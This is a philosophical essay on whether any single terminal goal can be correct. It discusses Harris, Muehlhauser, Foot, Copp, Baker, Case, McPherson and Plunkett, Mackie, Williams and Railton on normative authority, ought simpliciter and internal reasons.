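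Harris starts from a single case, the worst possible misery for everyone. He thinks that if anything is bad, this is. Every other possible state of the world is then better, and ethics becomes what he calls a navigation problem of finding out how to move away from the valleys and towards the peaks.

Simon Rippon, in the Uehiro Centre's *Sam Harris, the Naturalistic Fallacy, and the Slipperiness of “Well-Being”*, reconstructed the argument like this:

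1. The right action is whichever one maximises well-being.
2. Well-being is the balance of certain conscious states.
3. Scientists can measure the balance of those states.
4. So scientists can, indirectly, measure how right an action is.

Rippon compared Harris's argument with an argument that accountants can measure a business's economic success, because success is profit and profit is income minus outgoings. The accountants' argument works because each of its premises could be true by definition. He thinks Harris's argument looks similar but isn't, because "well-being" changes its meaning halfway through. In the first premise, it seems to mean "whatever makes a life go better", which makes the premise hard to deny. In the second, it has to mean something a scientist could measure, such as the balance of pleasure over pain. If it has the measurable meaning throughout, Harris has to show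 that we ought to maximise that balance. If it has the other meaning throughout, he has to show that only conscious states make a life go better, and that things like knowledge or a person's reputation after her death don't.

A reader called Greg replied that science can tell us what we ought to do *if* we want to maximise well-being, and that this was enough for him. He added that he had no idea what "X ought to do A" could mean without a goal. This is very close to the second step of the three-step position. Rippon answered that Greg could take being moral as the goal. Greg then asked what was wrong with defining a moral person as one who maximises well-being, which took them back to Moore's problem. Greg can define "moral" that way, but a reader who wants to know whether to maximise well-being then learns only that Greg would call her moral if she did.

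### Born's objection and Harris's answer

In 2013 Harris invited critics to refute him in under 1,000 words, offering $2,000 for the best essay and $20,000 for one that changed his mind. The philosopher Russell Blackford chose the winner from more than 400 entries. It was by Ryan Born, who had taught philosophy at Georgia State University, and Harris published it in *The Moral Landscape Challenge* (2014).

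Born argued that Harris assumes the answers to the most basic questions his science of morality is meant to investigate, namely that well-being is what is good and that we ought to maximise it. Scientists can then fill in the details, such as which institutions make people happy, but no experiment supports either assumption. Blackford reported that this was one of the most common objections in the contest.

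Harris had already replied to this objection in his book, where he pointed out that every science presupposes some values. Physicists value logical consistency and evidence, and they can't defend those values without relying on them. Medicine presupposes that health is good. Born thought both comparisons fail. Physicists' commitment to logic and evidence doesn't determine which theory will win, whereas Harris's assumptions determine in advance which moral theory wins. And a medicine that didn't aim at health would hardly make sense, but we can understand a morality that doesn't treat well-being as the highest good, since serious philosophers defend several such moralities.

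Another entrant, Sloan (2014), argued in *Mainstream science of morality contradicts Sam Harris' central claim* that researchers have identified the function of morality as increasing the benefits of cooperation in groups, and have found no single ultimate goal behind moral behaviour. This rival scientific account also faces a version of Born's objection, because the fact that morality helps groups cooperate doesn't settle whether cooperation is worth pursuing.

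Harris (2014), in *Clarifying the Moral Landscape*, replied that Born was asking more of a science of morality than any science can deliver. He argued that physicists can't justify the intellectual tools they need to do physics, and we don't call physics unscientific for that. He regards the badness of the worst possible misery for everyone as an intuition just as basic as our intuitions about logic and causes. He also denied having settled the results in advance, since the moral landscape may have countless different peaks, many stranger than anyone can imagine.

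Harris is right that his assumptions leave a lot to discover, but the discoveries would all be about how to reach well-being and what forms it can take. Born was asking why well-being is the end. The comparison with physics doesn't clearly help Harris either. If Hempel was right that we should follow the rules of scientific testing because we want reliable information, a defender of the position in three steps can accept the whole comparison. Physics would serve people who want to understand the world and Harris's science would serve people who want well-being, and neither would show that its end is correct. The comparison helps Harris only if we ought to respect evidence regardless of what we want.

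The case of universal misery also doesn't prove as much as Harris needs it to. As Blackford pointed out, we can agree that universal misery is terrible without agreeing how to rank everything else. We can also think that misery is bad for its own sake without thinking that nothing else is.

To close that gap, Harris challenged his critics to name anything worth caring about that has no actual or potential effect on anyone's experience. He doesn't believe people care about fairness or loyalty apart from how these affect our lives. But even if everything we value affects experience, we may not value it for that reason. Suppose a novelist wants people to read her books after her death. The books would affect those readers' experience, but she may care more that they understand what she wrote than that they enjoy it. Harris could say that she values one particular kind of experience. But that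 would stretch "well-being" to include whatever she wants from her readers, and she could no longer use it to decide what to want.

### "Should" without an imperative

Harris's account of "should" is close to the view that ties it to ends. He holds that "you shouldn't lie" means the same as "lying needlessly complicates people's lives, destroys reputations, and undermines trust". He also denies that there is any imperative to be good, just as there is none to be smart or sane. He says a person may want the wrong things, by which he means things that will reliably make them miserable.

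So Harris does think terminal goals can be wrong, but only by a standard he has built into the word "good". Imagine a man who knows that counting grass will make him miserable and wants to do it anyway. Harris can say that the man is wrong about what is good, in the only moral sense of "good" that Harris understands. The man might accept this and keep counting, since Harris also says he has no obligation to stop. He might be missing something he would love, as Harris suggests many of us are, and it would be useful to tell him so. But whether knowing this would change his goal depends on the man and can't be deduced from the meaning of "good".

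### Tell me what you mean

If people mean different things by "good", we could answer each of them separately. Luke Muehlhauser proposed this in a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism*. He began with the old question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. There is nothing left to argue about once we separate two meanings of "sound", because the tree causes vibrations in the air but no experience of hearing.

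Muehlhauser imagined an "austere metaethicist" who treats moral questions in the same way. When Harris asks whether religious totalitarianism is better than a northern European welfare state, the metaethicist asks what he means by "better". Harris says he means whatever tends to maximise the well-being of conscious creatures, and the metaethicist replies that, on the evidence, the welfare state does. If a theologian instead says that "ought" means "approved of by a just and loving God", the metaethicist answers that there are no gods, so the definition doesn't refer to anything.

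On this approach, if I tell you that by "good" I mean "pleasant", you can't usefully ask me Moore's question, whether pleasant things are good. For the ordinary word, which nobody has defined, Muehlhauser borrowed Yudkowsky's reply that the question always feels open because what people mean by "good" is so complicated that any short definition leaves something out. That may well explain why "pleasure" doesn't satisfy us as a definition. But nobody can write out the full definition, so we can't check whether the question would still feel open if we had it.

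An example from Rippon shows how much the austere approach leaves unsettled. Blue will have a lifetime well-being of 10 and Red will have 5. We can give 6 more units to Blue or 5 more to Red. Suppose Tom uses "right" to mean "produces the largest total well-being", and Eve uses it to mean "leaves people's well-being as equal as possible". Helping Blue gives a total of 21 and a gap of 11, while helping Red gives a total of 20 and no gap.

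The austere metaethicist tells Tom that it is right to help Blue and tells Eve that it is right to help Red. Both answers are true, and Tom and Eve can each accept the other's, since "helping Blue produces the larger total" doesn't contradict "helping Red leaves them more equal". They could even stop using the word "right". But only one of Blue and Red will get the extra units, and Tom and Eve still disagree about which. The falling tree case is different because nobody had to do anything about the sound.

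Readers of the post made a related objection. One, asr, pointed out that people routinely disagree about whether an act is moral, talk it over and sometimes change their minds, without changing their definitions or even having clear ones. He gave the example of Americans who came to oppose official racism during the twentieth century. Muehlhauser replied that someone who can't say what she means by "ought" hasn't asked a meaningful question. This seems too strict, because Americans who wondered whether racism was wrong were asking a meaningful question even if they couldn't have defined "wrong".

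Wei Dai, another reader, thought that people who argue about whether there are moral truths want to know about the *intended* meaning of moral words, which they may share even though nobody can state it. Hardly anyone was asking whether people can stipulate different definitions, which is easy to show. Muehlhauser agreed that he hadn't dissolved the question people are really asking. In the post itself, he wrote that he suspected a stipulated definition of "ought" never matches what the speaker intends.

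He therefore left a further task to an "empathic metaethicist", who would help someone who doesn't know what she means by "right" by working out which processes in her brain produced her question. He admitted that nobody yet knows how to do this in detail. Even if somebody succeeds, they will only have discovered what she means. If Tom's and Eve's brains contain different standards, each will have learned something about themselves, but they will still have to decide whether to help Blue or Red.

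Muehlhauser did argue in general that nothing can be missing. He thought that "ought", whatever we mean by it, ultimately refers either to the world of mathematics and physics or to nothing. He acknowledged that this assumes reductionism, the view that everything real belongs to that world. Moore denied that goodness belongs to it, so the argument wouldn't have persuaded him.

### What follows from being rude

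Moore's argument works best against very general words such as "good". In her 1958 paper *Moral Arguments*, Philippa Foot used a more specific word, "rude", as a counterexample to noncognitivists such as R. M. Hare. They held that evaluative words guide action, and that no conclusion containing such a word follows from premises that don't guide action. "Rude" is evaluative because we use it to express disapproval of behaviour and discourage it. But Foot thought that behaviour is rude when it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, and whether it does so is a matter of fact. If we accept that a guest offended his host by yawning contemptuously through her speech, we can't then deny that he was rude.

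The question "It caused offence by showing a lack of respect, but was it rude?" doesn't sound open in the way that "It is pleasant, but is it good?" does. Hare could answer that "rude" combines a description with an expression of disapproval, and that a man who thinks manners are nonsense will accept the description but refuse to use the word. I think Foot's example survives this objection, because refusing to use a word isn't the same as denying that it applies, and the man can still tell which guests are being rude.

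It is much less clear that he has a reason to be polite. Suppose a diplomat refuses to shake hands with a torturer at a reception. She means to show disrespect and she causes offence, but she may be doing what she should. She can agree that she is being rude and still ask whether that counts against her action at all.

Foot later took up this problem herself in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), which discusses a club whose rules forbid members to bring ladies into the smoking room. The rule still applies to a member who is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. The club secretary won't withdraw "you shouldn't bring her in here" on learning this. Foot thought that such a rule doesn't by itself give the member a reason to obey, and that moral rules might be no different. Somebody could define a "worthy" goal as precisely as Foot defined "rude",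 so that the facts settled which goals were worthy. We would still need to know whether that standard, or any other, has authority over what we do.

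## Is the idea of one correct terminal goal incoherent?

A standard has normative authority if it has the power to settle what to do, and most people think that the rules of chess and etiquette lack this power. Suppose Nadia believes that reducing suffering is the one correct terminal goal, and a sceptic asks her what makes it correct. She seems to have three options:

- She can name a further end that less suffering would serve, such as a stable society. But then she is assessing her goal as a means.
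- She can use the goal itself as the standard. Reducing suffering certainly serves the end of reducing suffering, but counting grass passes the same test.
- She can name a standard that doesn't depend on any end. But then she has to explain why it has authority over people who don't care about it.

Only an independent standard would give Nadia what she wants. The sceptic can fairly ask her to explain the standard's authority, but a claim can be coherent and true before anyone can explain it. People knew that the moon affects the tides long before Newton explained how. To show that Nadia's claim is *incoherent*, the sceptic has to derive a contradiction from it or show that "authority" has no clear meaning here.

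### Gyges and his ring

David Copp (1997), in *The Ring of Gyges*, looked for a contradiction. In Plato's story, a shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible, and he can use it to kill the king and take the throne. Copp supposes that this would be good for Gyges but morally wrong. Gyges then ought to kill the king by the standard of self-interest, but ought not to by the standard of morality. We also want to know what he ought *simpliciter* to do, which means what he ought to do full stop, not merely by the standard of some domain. Nadia needs this kind of "ought" too, because she thinks people ought simpliciter to pursue her goal.

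Copp thinks there is nothing that Gyges ought simpliciter to do. Morality and self-interest each rank first by their own standards, so neither ranking shows which is more important overall. Suppose some standard S is the most important. Copp assumes that this requires an authoritative standard, R, that ranks S first. If R is S itself, then S has nothing in its favour except that it ranks itself first, which is equally true of self-interest. If R is a different standard, its ranking matters only if R is more important than S, in which case S isn't the most important standard.

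In a note, Copp considered two ways out. The first is that R and S are equally important. But something would have to make them equal, and if each does so by endorsing the other, we have only made the circle larger. The second is that R and S can't be compared. Then S comes first according to a standard of uncertain importance, and another standard might outrank R and put S last. We would need yet another standard to rule this out.

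Copp compared his conclusion to Kenneth Arrow's theorem in economics, which shows that no method of turning individual people's rankings into a ranking for society meets certain reasonable conditions. A simple case shows the kind of trouble that can arise. Suppose three standards rank three goals, from best to worst, as follows:

| Standard | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Knowledge | Friendship | Fame |
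| Second | Friendship | Fame | Knowledge |
| Third | Fame | Knowledge | Friendship |

If the majority decides, knowledge beats friendship by two standards to one, friendship beats fame, and fame beats knowledge, so no goal beats both of the others. The comparison with Arrow's theorem is limited, though, because the theorem applies to methods that use only rankings. If we also knew how much each standard mattered, we could weigh one against another, as Mira weighed her migraine against her exam. Copp's argument is meant to show that no set of weights could have authority over any other set.

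### Does authority have to come from a standard?

Copp's argument assumes that a standard can be the most important only if a standard ranks it first. Baker, in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, agrees with much of Copp's conclusion but rejects this assumption. Following Owen McLeod, he points out that a standard could be the most important "in virtue of nothing at all". Philosophers who think that normative facts aren't natural facts already believe that some normative facts have no further explanation, so they could accept one more without much difficulty. If normative facts are natural facts, then some natural fact makes the standard the most important, and no other standard has to rank it first, just as a building's height makes it the tallest in a city.

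The comparison with buildings makes Nadia's view look stronger than it is, since we know how to measure height and she hasn't told us how to measure authority. But it does show that Copp's contradiction is avoidable. *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter* (Brown 2023) explains that McLeod also doubted there was a contradiction. S could be the most important standard for deciding how to act, while R is the most important for justifying standards. R would then need a justification of its own, and so on without end. Dale Dorsey considers this regress a serious problem, but Killoren thinks it may be harmless.

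Evan Tiffany reached a conclusion like Copp's without claiming to find a contradiction. On Baker's account, Tiffany starts from the many things people cite to justify what they do, including desires, laws, beauty, manners and morality. Psychologists can study how a person combines these, but we can answer how she *should* combine them only from some standpoint, and other standpoints will give other answers. Tiffany thinks a person can still be committed to morality, in the way that an ice hockey fan supports the Canucks over the Maple Leafs without thinking that a deep truth justifies her choice.

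Tiffany admits that this view doesn't follow logically from the variety of reasons. Baker describes his argument as one from pessimism: the considerations are so different that a non-arbitrary way of weighing them seems unlikely to exist. That is a reason to doubt Nadia's claim, but it doesn't make the claim incoherent.

### Does "authority" mean anything?

Baker's own argument is about meaning. Gyges's trouble is that too many "oughts" apply to him, so it isn't obvious how one more would help. Philosophers reply that the ought simpliciter *overrides* the others, *trumps* them or has more *force*. Baker points out that these are metaphors, taken from politics, card games and physics. If we replace them with normative words, and say that Gyges *ought* to follow the ought simpliciter, we have to ask which "ought" we are using. If we replace them with psychological words, and say that the ought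 simpliciter is the one Gyges will act on, we are no longer talking about what he ought to do, since a strong enough desire would also make him act.

Saying that the ought simpliciter takes everything into account doesn't explain what it means, because two people can consider exactly the same things and weigh them differently. Two of Mira's friends, for example, might recommend different drugs, though neither has overlooked anything. If we add that everything must have the weight it *ought* to have, we still need to explain what this "ought" means.

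We can't define every word in other terms, and plenty of undefined words are perfectly clear. Baker's answer is that "normative authority" is a philosopher's term of art, so the people who use it have to explain it. In *The Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) agree that the phrase is technical but think it describes a contrast that people already draw. Suppose a child called Jacob makes a rule that visitors to his treehouse must speak in rhyme. Most of us see a difference between what a visitor ought to do by Jacob's rule and what she really ought to do.

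Baker has also softened his claim. In the abstract of the version he presented in 2016, he called the idea of an ought simpliciter incoherent. In the abstract of the published chapter, he says instead that the only coherent version of the idea has "preposterous" consequences about what we ought to do. An idea with preposterous consequences is probably false, but we have to understand it to see those consequences.

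Brown defends the idea by first asking why Gyges is in conflict. "Morally, he ought to spare the king" and "for his own sake, he ought to kill the king" can both be true. They conflict only if each judgment commits him to acting on it, and Brown denies that they do. On his account, only a judgment about what Gyges ought simpliciter to do commits him to acting, and this makes it special.

Baker could ask whether "commits" is itself a covertly normative word. Brown might answer that Gyges would be incoherent if he judged that he ought simpliciter to spare the king but still planned to kill him. We can understand this incoherence without knowing which standard, if any, has authority. So Brown's account helps explain what Nadia means, but it gives us no reason to think she is right.

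### A twinge or an electric shock

A popular argument for the ought simpliciter starts with cases where a lot is at stake by one standard and very little by another. *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason* (Hambly 2024) uses a version of an example from Roger Crisp. You must go through one of two doors. If you take door A, you feel a slight twinge in your leg. If you take door B, you don't, but a stranger gets an extremely painful electric shock. You ought to take door B for your own sake, and morally you ought to take door A. But most people want to add that you just plain ought to take door A.

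Normative pluralists deny that there is any such further fact. Mathea Sagdahl is an unusual pluralist, because she thinks the concept of an ought simpliciter is "coherent but empty". One of her replies to cases like the two doors is that door B may not be better for you, since the kind of person who would choose it is likely to have a worse life. If so, morality and self-interest both favour door A, and a pluralist can say that you ought to take it "all things considered", meaning only that every relevant standard supports that choice.

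This depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure and pain count, or only getting what you want, we can easily imagine someone who does better by taking door B. Sagdahl also replies that such a person would be very strange. He would feel no guilt, care nothing for love or respect, and run no risk of punishment, so we shouldn't trust our intuitions about him. Hambly answers that this doubt would also affect Sagdahl's own judgment that this person has sufficient reason to take door A. That is a good reply if Sagdahl's judgment also rests on intuition, but Sagdahl could try to support it with a theory instead.

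Larger sums make the pluralist's position look worse. Case (2016), in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, discusses Sagdahl's example of someone who must either pay $200,000 or let everyone in the Falkland Islands die. Paying would be a real sacrifice, so Sagdahl can't say that self-interest obviously favours it, and she suggests that either choice may be rationally acceptable. Case asks what she would say if the price were $3,000.

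### Gyges enters a magic contest

Case doesn't consider these examples decisive, and he adds one in which the standards agree. Suppose the king of Lydia is about to abdicate, and the Lydians will choose his successor by a magic contest. With his ring, Gyges can win it legitimately. He now has a third option, which is as good for him as seizing the throne and morally as good as remaining a shepherd:

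| | Remain a shepherd | Seize the throne | Win the contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | −1,000 | +1,000 | +1,000 |
| Morality | +1,000 | −1,000 | +1,000 |

Gyges obviously ought to enter the contest. But this can't be the moral "ought", since staying a shepherd is morally just as good, and it can't be the "ought" of self-interest, since seizing the throne is just as good for him. Case concludes that it is the "ought" simpliciter. He adds that we can see this without knowing what the two standards are, as long as both give us genuine reasons.

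Copp came close to granting this when he allowed that if all the standards favour the same option, any plausible supreme standard would select it as "best, period". A pluralist could also reply that it is immoral to disregard your own interests for no reason, so morality slightly favours the contest over staying a shepherd. If self-interest similarly favours winning honestly, neither standard is indifferent and we don't need another "ought". But this reply depends on disputed views about morality and well-being, and the choice seems obvious without them.

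Case's argument works only if the list of standards is limited. If there are also standards of immorality and self-destruction, winning the contest is the worst option by both. Pluralists therefore have to decide which standards give us reasons. Tiffany seems willing to include nearly all of them, even those of rudeness and anarchy. Case replies that if every standard gives us reasons, none really does, because there will always be reasons of every kind on every side.

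Copp shortens the list of standards by counting only those that people need to deal with some basic human problem, as they need morality to live together. Tiffany asks why living together peacefully is a problem to be solved, when a group of anarchists might want to solve the problem of too much security. Case adds that if a "problem" is just whatever makes most people anxious, it is mysterious why anxiety should determine what gives us reasons, and that if a problem is something we *ought* to solve, Copp has to say by which standard we ought to solve it.

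Case thinks that believers in an ought simpliciter can escape this difficulty, since for them the standards that count are the ones we ought simpliciter to care about. He says this isn't arbitrary, because the ought simpliciter is authoritative by definition. But a definition doesn't guarantee that anything fits it. If Nadia defines the correct goal as the one with supreme authority, she still has to show that such a goal exists and that it is reducing suffering rather than counting grass.

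If Case is right about the contest, the ought simpliciter isn't incoherent, because there is at least one thing that Gyges ought simpliciter to do. But this only helps Nadia a little, because it doesn't settle what Gyges should do when there is no contest. People who argue about terminal goals are usually in that position, because each goal does better by some standard that matters and worse by another.

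### Is authority one thing?

Even if "authority" has a meaning, it might have several. McPherson proposes understanding it through cases where someone is torn. For example, someone might think that morally she must stay and help, but that for her own sake she should take the money and run, and ask herself what she ought to do given both. On McPherson's account, she ought to do whatever counts as succeeding at choosing non-arbitrarily. Tossing a coin would be arbitrary.

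McPherson and Plunkett point out that examples like the coin don't determine exactly which choices are arbitrary. Several slightly different definitions fit all the examples, and each gives a slightly different "ought". There also seem to be kinds of authority that don't concern choice. Suppose your boss is bigoted and would make your life miserable if he noticed your indignation. Indignation is the fitting response to his bigotry, though you may well have good reason to suppress it. Or suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy person for their organs. People can agree that the world would be better if the surgeon did it and still disagree about whether he ought to.

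McPherson and Plunkett use "Discord" for the possibility that several notions of authority are equally good and can conflict. They don't endorse it, but they think philosophers have neglected it. If Discord is true, Nadia's claim may be ambiguous. "The fewest deaths" might be the best outcome for the surgeon's patients but not the goal he ought to pursue, and there might be no further fact about which of these makes a goal correct. She could still be right if one goal ranked first under every notion of authority.

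Howard and Laskowski (2025), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, argue that we don't need the notion of authority. Drunk driving is worse than an illegal pawn move because drunk driving kills people, and adding that the reasons against it are authoritative explains nothing more. On their view, all our reasons, including moral reasons and reasons of self-interest, belong to a single set. What we ought to do, all things considered, is whatever the whole set favours. We therefore don't need a supreme standard to choose between standards such as morality and self-interest, so Copp's question about what ranks the supreme standard first doesn't arise.

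This seems to put etiquette on the same scale as morality. Howard and Laskowski accept that, comparing the two to a cent and a dollar, which are both money but differ greatly in value. They also consider the objection that taking account of every reason can't be what makes an "ought" special, because someone could do that and still weigh the reasons differently. They reply that a different weighing gives a false answer to the question of what to do.

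McPherson and Plunkett disagree in a chapter for the same 2025 volume. They claim that what the rules of Jacob's treehouse justify has no authority at all, even if we take all the facts into account. Howard and Laskowski answer that someone who brings moral reasons into her deliberation is no longer deliberating only about Jacob's rules. That seems right, but it assumes that moral reasons have a weight that doesn't come from the rules.

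Nadia's sceptic can therefore ask what gives the reasons their weights. Howard and Laskowski describe a virtuous person who wants good things in proportion to how good they are, and reasons only about how to get them. This assumes that some terminal goals deserve to be wanted more than others. They also say they are setting aside philosophers who doubt that the question of what to do has a final answer. If they are right, Nadia no longer has to explain a mysterious extra property called authority, but she does have to explain why suffering counts against an action even for someone who doesn't care about it.

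### False, unknowable or not unique

Case compares pluralists to atheists, who can deny that God exists without thinking that the idea of God is incoherent. J. L. Mackie took this attitude to objective values in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought that ordinary moral claims are meant to bind people regardless of what those people want, so he would have rejected the second step of the three-step position. But he also thought that nothing binds people in this way, so all such claims are false. His view is called an error theory because it implies that people who make moral claims are mistaken.

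Mackie accepted that claims can be true or false relative to a standard. Judges at a sheepdog trial, for example, can be right or wrong about which dog performed best. But he had two main arguments against objective values. First, the differences between societies' moral codes are easier to explain by their ways of life than by better and worse perceptions of objective values. Second, objective values would be unlike anything else we know of, which he called the argument from queerness. A correct goal would somehow have the requirement to pursue it built in, and we would need a special faculty to detect this.

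The argument from queerness counts against Nadia's third option, because that option adds something very odd to her picture of the world. But many strange things have turned out to exist, and an odd claim need not contradict itself. She can also deny that a correct goal must move everyone who recognises it. If Mackie is right, her claim is false, so it must be meaningful.

Her claim might also be true but unknowable. There was an exact number of blades of grass on Max's lawn a year ago, even if nobody counted them and nobody can find out now. *Moral Skepticism*, a chapter for a Routledge companion (2014), points out that people can seriously doubt moral knowledge without doubting knowledge in general. McPherson and Plunkett mention the related possibility that one kind of fact has unique authority because of an explanation human minds can't grasp. That would be an unsatisfying answer to the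 sceptic's demand for an explanation, and it would give Nadia no reason to believe in her goal rather than someone else's.

There may instead be several correct terminal goals. Skorupski (2001) thinks that practical reason, broadly understood, includes a wide variety of principles, such as prudence, that are justified in their own right, though other considerations can defeat them.

Hambly suggests how an ought simpliciter could work without requiring one particular option. If O(A or B) means "you ought simpliciter to do A or B", it implies neither O(A) nor O(B). Buridan's ass ought to eat from one of the two piles of hay, but there is no particular pile it ought to eat from. Similarly, Cepheus might be required to save either his kingdom or his daughter, so he would be wrong to save neither but may choose which to save.

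This could happen because his options are equally good or because they can't be compared. We can tell which by improving one of them slightly. Suppose saving Joppa would also save a goat from a neighbouring village. If the options were equally good before, the goat should make saving Joppa better. If that seems absurd, the options probably weren't equal, and perhaps nothing makes one better than the other.

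Sagdahl thinks that moral reasons and reasons of self-interest can't be compared. She takes from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick the idea that each of us is both a separate individual and part of a larger whole, and that different things are reasonable from each point of view. Hambly asks why these two points of view should be special, since we also belong to families and nations. Hambly also broadly agrees with Derek Parfit that we don't need a third, neutral point of view to compare the two sets of reasons, because we can compare them from the point of view we already have.

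The twinge and the electric shock also make it hard to believe that such reasons are never comparable. But some may be comparable and others not. In that case, the ought simpliciter would rule out letting the Falkland Islanders die to save $3,000 but leave Cepheus free to choose. The idea that there is one correct terminal goal would then be coherent but false. The third step of the three-step position, that no terminal goal is correct, would also be false.

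### Would the same argument undermine standards for belief?

Suppose Ruth believes what the evidence supports, and Owen follows the opposite rule and expects whatever has happened so far to stop happening. A sceptic asks Ruth what makes her rule correct. If she says it leads to true beliefs, she is assessing it as a means. If she says the evidence supports relying on evidence, she is using the rule to defend itself, and Owen can do that too. His rule has always failed, so by his own rule he should expect it to succeed from now on. If she says Owen ought to follow the evidence whatever he wants, she has to explain why evidence has that authority over him.

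If this trilemma shows that no terminal goal can be correct, it seems to show that no standard for belief can be correct either. But then nobody ought to accept the trilemma, however good the argument for it. Philosophers call this a "companions in guilt" argument, because it defends one kind of claim by showing that a more widely accepted kind faces the same objection. The phrase comes from Mackie, who thought this was the best reply for people who believe in objective values. Terence Cuneo developed it at length in *The Normative Web* (2007), arguing that facts about what we have reason to believe share all the features that seem objectionable in moral facts.

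One answer is that Ruth's rule is only a hypothetical imperative, like the rules of science on Hempel's account, and that we should never have expected more. Thomas Kelly gives an example that makes this hard to accept. Suppose you don't want to know how a film ends, and a friend blurts it out. Believing her serves none of your goals, but you still seem to have a reason to believe her. Hempel could reply that you have a standing goal of being well informed, but here you plainly don't want the information.

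Chris Heathwood instead treats claims about evidence as claims about probability. On this view, your friend's remark is evidence about the ending because it makes that ending more likely, whether or not you want to know. Owen is then wrong about what is likely, whatever his goals are. The sceptic about terminal goals can accept this, since it doesn't imply that Owen ought simpliciter to believe what is likely.

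Other sceptics accept that standards for belief have no special authority either. Jonas Olson, who defends an error theory, denies that this defeats his own argument, because an argument can have true premises and a true conclusion even if nobody has an irreducible reason to believe it. Bart Streumer extends the error theory to all normative judgments. He argues that we can't really believe the resulting theory, but he doesn't think this makes it false.

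Pluralists have an easier time, because they never denied that there are standards for belief. Baker gives the example of someone who finds evidence against a friend. By the standards of evidence she ought to doubt his innocence, and by the standards of loyalty she ought not to. Baker can likewise say that by the standards of evidence we ought to accept a good argument against the ought simpliciter. But he can't say that someone who ignores the argument out of loyalty to Kant is doing anything wrong full stop.

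The comparison also tends to hide a difference between beliefs and goals. If Owen believes that the sun won't rise tomorrow and it does, his belief was false, and we don't need a standard for belief to say so. Hume thought that desires couldn't be false in this way. So even if evidence has no authority over Owen, his beliefs can be wrong in a way that a terminal goal perhaps can't.

The comparison still has some use for Nadia. If the sceptic says a standard can't have authority unless someone can explain where that authority comes from, she can ask him to explain the authority of evidence. Most people are more confident that Ruth is right and Owen is wrong than they are of any theory about authority. But even if Ruth's rule binds everyone, whatever they want, it is a rule about what to believe. Nadia would need another argument to get from that rule to the goal of reducing suffering.

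## Would full information and clear reasoning lead everyone to the same ends?

Nadia might do better to claim only that people who don't care about suffering would care about it if they knew more and thought more clearly. This is a claim about how their desires would change, rather than a claim that her goal has authority over them. If everyone who reasoned well came to share her goal, it would be correct by a standard that all of them could accept as their own. But people might reason equally well and still end up with different goals.

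### Owen Wingrave and the army

In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Wingrave hates everything about military life. In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams asked whether there could still be a reason for him to join.

Williams distinguished two readings of "there is a reason for A to do X". On the internal reading, the statement is true only if doing X would serve a motive that A has or could reach by deliberating from his existing motives. On the external reading, it can be true whatever A's motives are. Williams counted loyalties, emotional habits and personal projects as motives, along with desires, and he didn't assume that motives were selfish.

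For Williams, a person's internal reasons depend on more than his current desires and the means to satisfy them. A motive that rests on a false belief gives him no reason, and he can have reasons he doesn't know about. Deliberation can also change what he wants. He might work out how to satisfy two desires by acting on one first, decide what would count as an entertaining evening, or stop wanting an outcome after imagining it in detail. Suppose a singer wants fame for its own sake but loses the desire when she pictures strangers photographing her at the supermarket. Williams can say that she had less reason to pursue fame than she thought, even though fame was one of her terminal goals.

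Williams objected that external reasons can't explain why people act. If something is a reason, people must sometimes be able to act on it. The mere fact that Wingrave has an external reason to enlist couldn't explain his enlisting, because it would be just as true while he was refusing. His belief that family honour is a reason to enlist might explain it, but someone who believes this already cares about family honour, so he has an internal reason.

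His family's speeches might wear Wingrave down until he believes he has a reason to join the army, but a defender of external reasons wants him to reach that belief by deliberating correctly. Williams thought Wingrave could deliberate only from motives he already has. If those motives lead him to the belief, he had an internal reason all along. Williams concluded that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else.

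The philosopher John McDowell answered that people can come to see a matter correctly without reasoning their way there. Someone who grew up without music may learn to hear what is good in a string quartet, though no argument from her earlier desires would have led her to it. McDowell seems right that a change of heart can be an improvement even if it doesn't come from reasoning. But then we need another way to tell improvements from other changes, because if Wingrave suddenly longed to be a soldier, his relatives would also say he had come to see things correctly.

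Williams thought there was no sharp line between rational thought, inspiration and conversion. He welcomed this vagueness because it leaves room for imagination in deciding what to do. It also means that there may be no definite answer to what a person has reason to do. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* suggests that his view might fail on its own terms because it relies on the idea of a "rationally sound" route from one motive to another. Finlay, in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, thinks philosophers have widely misunderstood Williams's argument, and finds weaknesses in four versions of the usual interpretation.

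Williams accepted the uncomfortable implication that a man who needs medicine has no internal reason to take it if he has no false beliefs and no amount of deliberation would make him care about his health. He added that we rarely know all this about anyone. When we tell such a man that he has a reason to take his medicine, we usually suspect that at some level he wants to be well. We can also call someone cruel, selfish or imprudent without claiming that he has a reason to change. Williams objected only to adding that he is irrational, which he called "bluff".

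### An adviser who knows everything

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) describes a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, will make him feel worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of his body, mind and circumstances, and who makes no errors of reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink clear fluids, and on Railton's account this makes them good for Lonnie, whatever Lonnie currently wants.

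A person's rational self has to give advice rather than set an example. Michael Smith discussed a squash player who is so angry after a humiliating defeat that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. If the player were perfectly calm and rational, he would walk over and shake hands. But if he walks over in his present state, he will hit his opponent. His rational self, knowing this, would advise him to leave the court.

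On Railton's account, evidence can support the claim that something is good for Lonnie. For example, Lonnie might drink some water by chance, feel better and gradually come to want it more than milk. But a goal that is correct for Lonnie needn't be correct for anybody else. Railton explained moral rightness separately, as what would be rational from a point of view that counts everyone's interests equally. He accepted that a rational person might have no reason to care about moral rightness.

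Lonnie's mistake is about means, since he wants milk in order to feel better. To test a terminal goal, we need someone like Max, who counts blades of grass for its own sake. His adviser, Max-Plus, knows exactly what it would be like to play the cello, raise a child or study botany. Max-Plus might well want Max to try one of them. But he might still want Max to carry on counting, and Railton's account would then support the counting.

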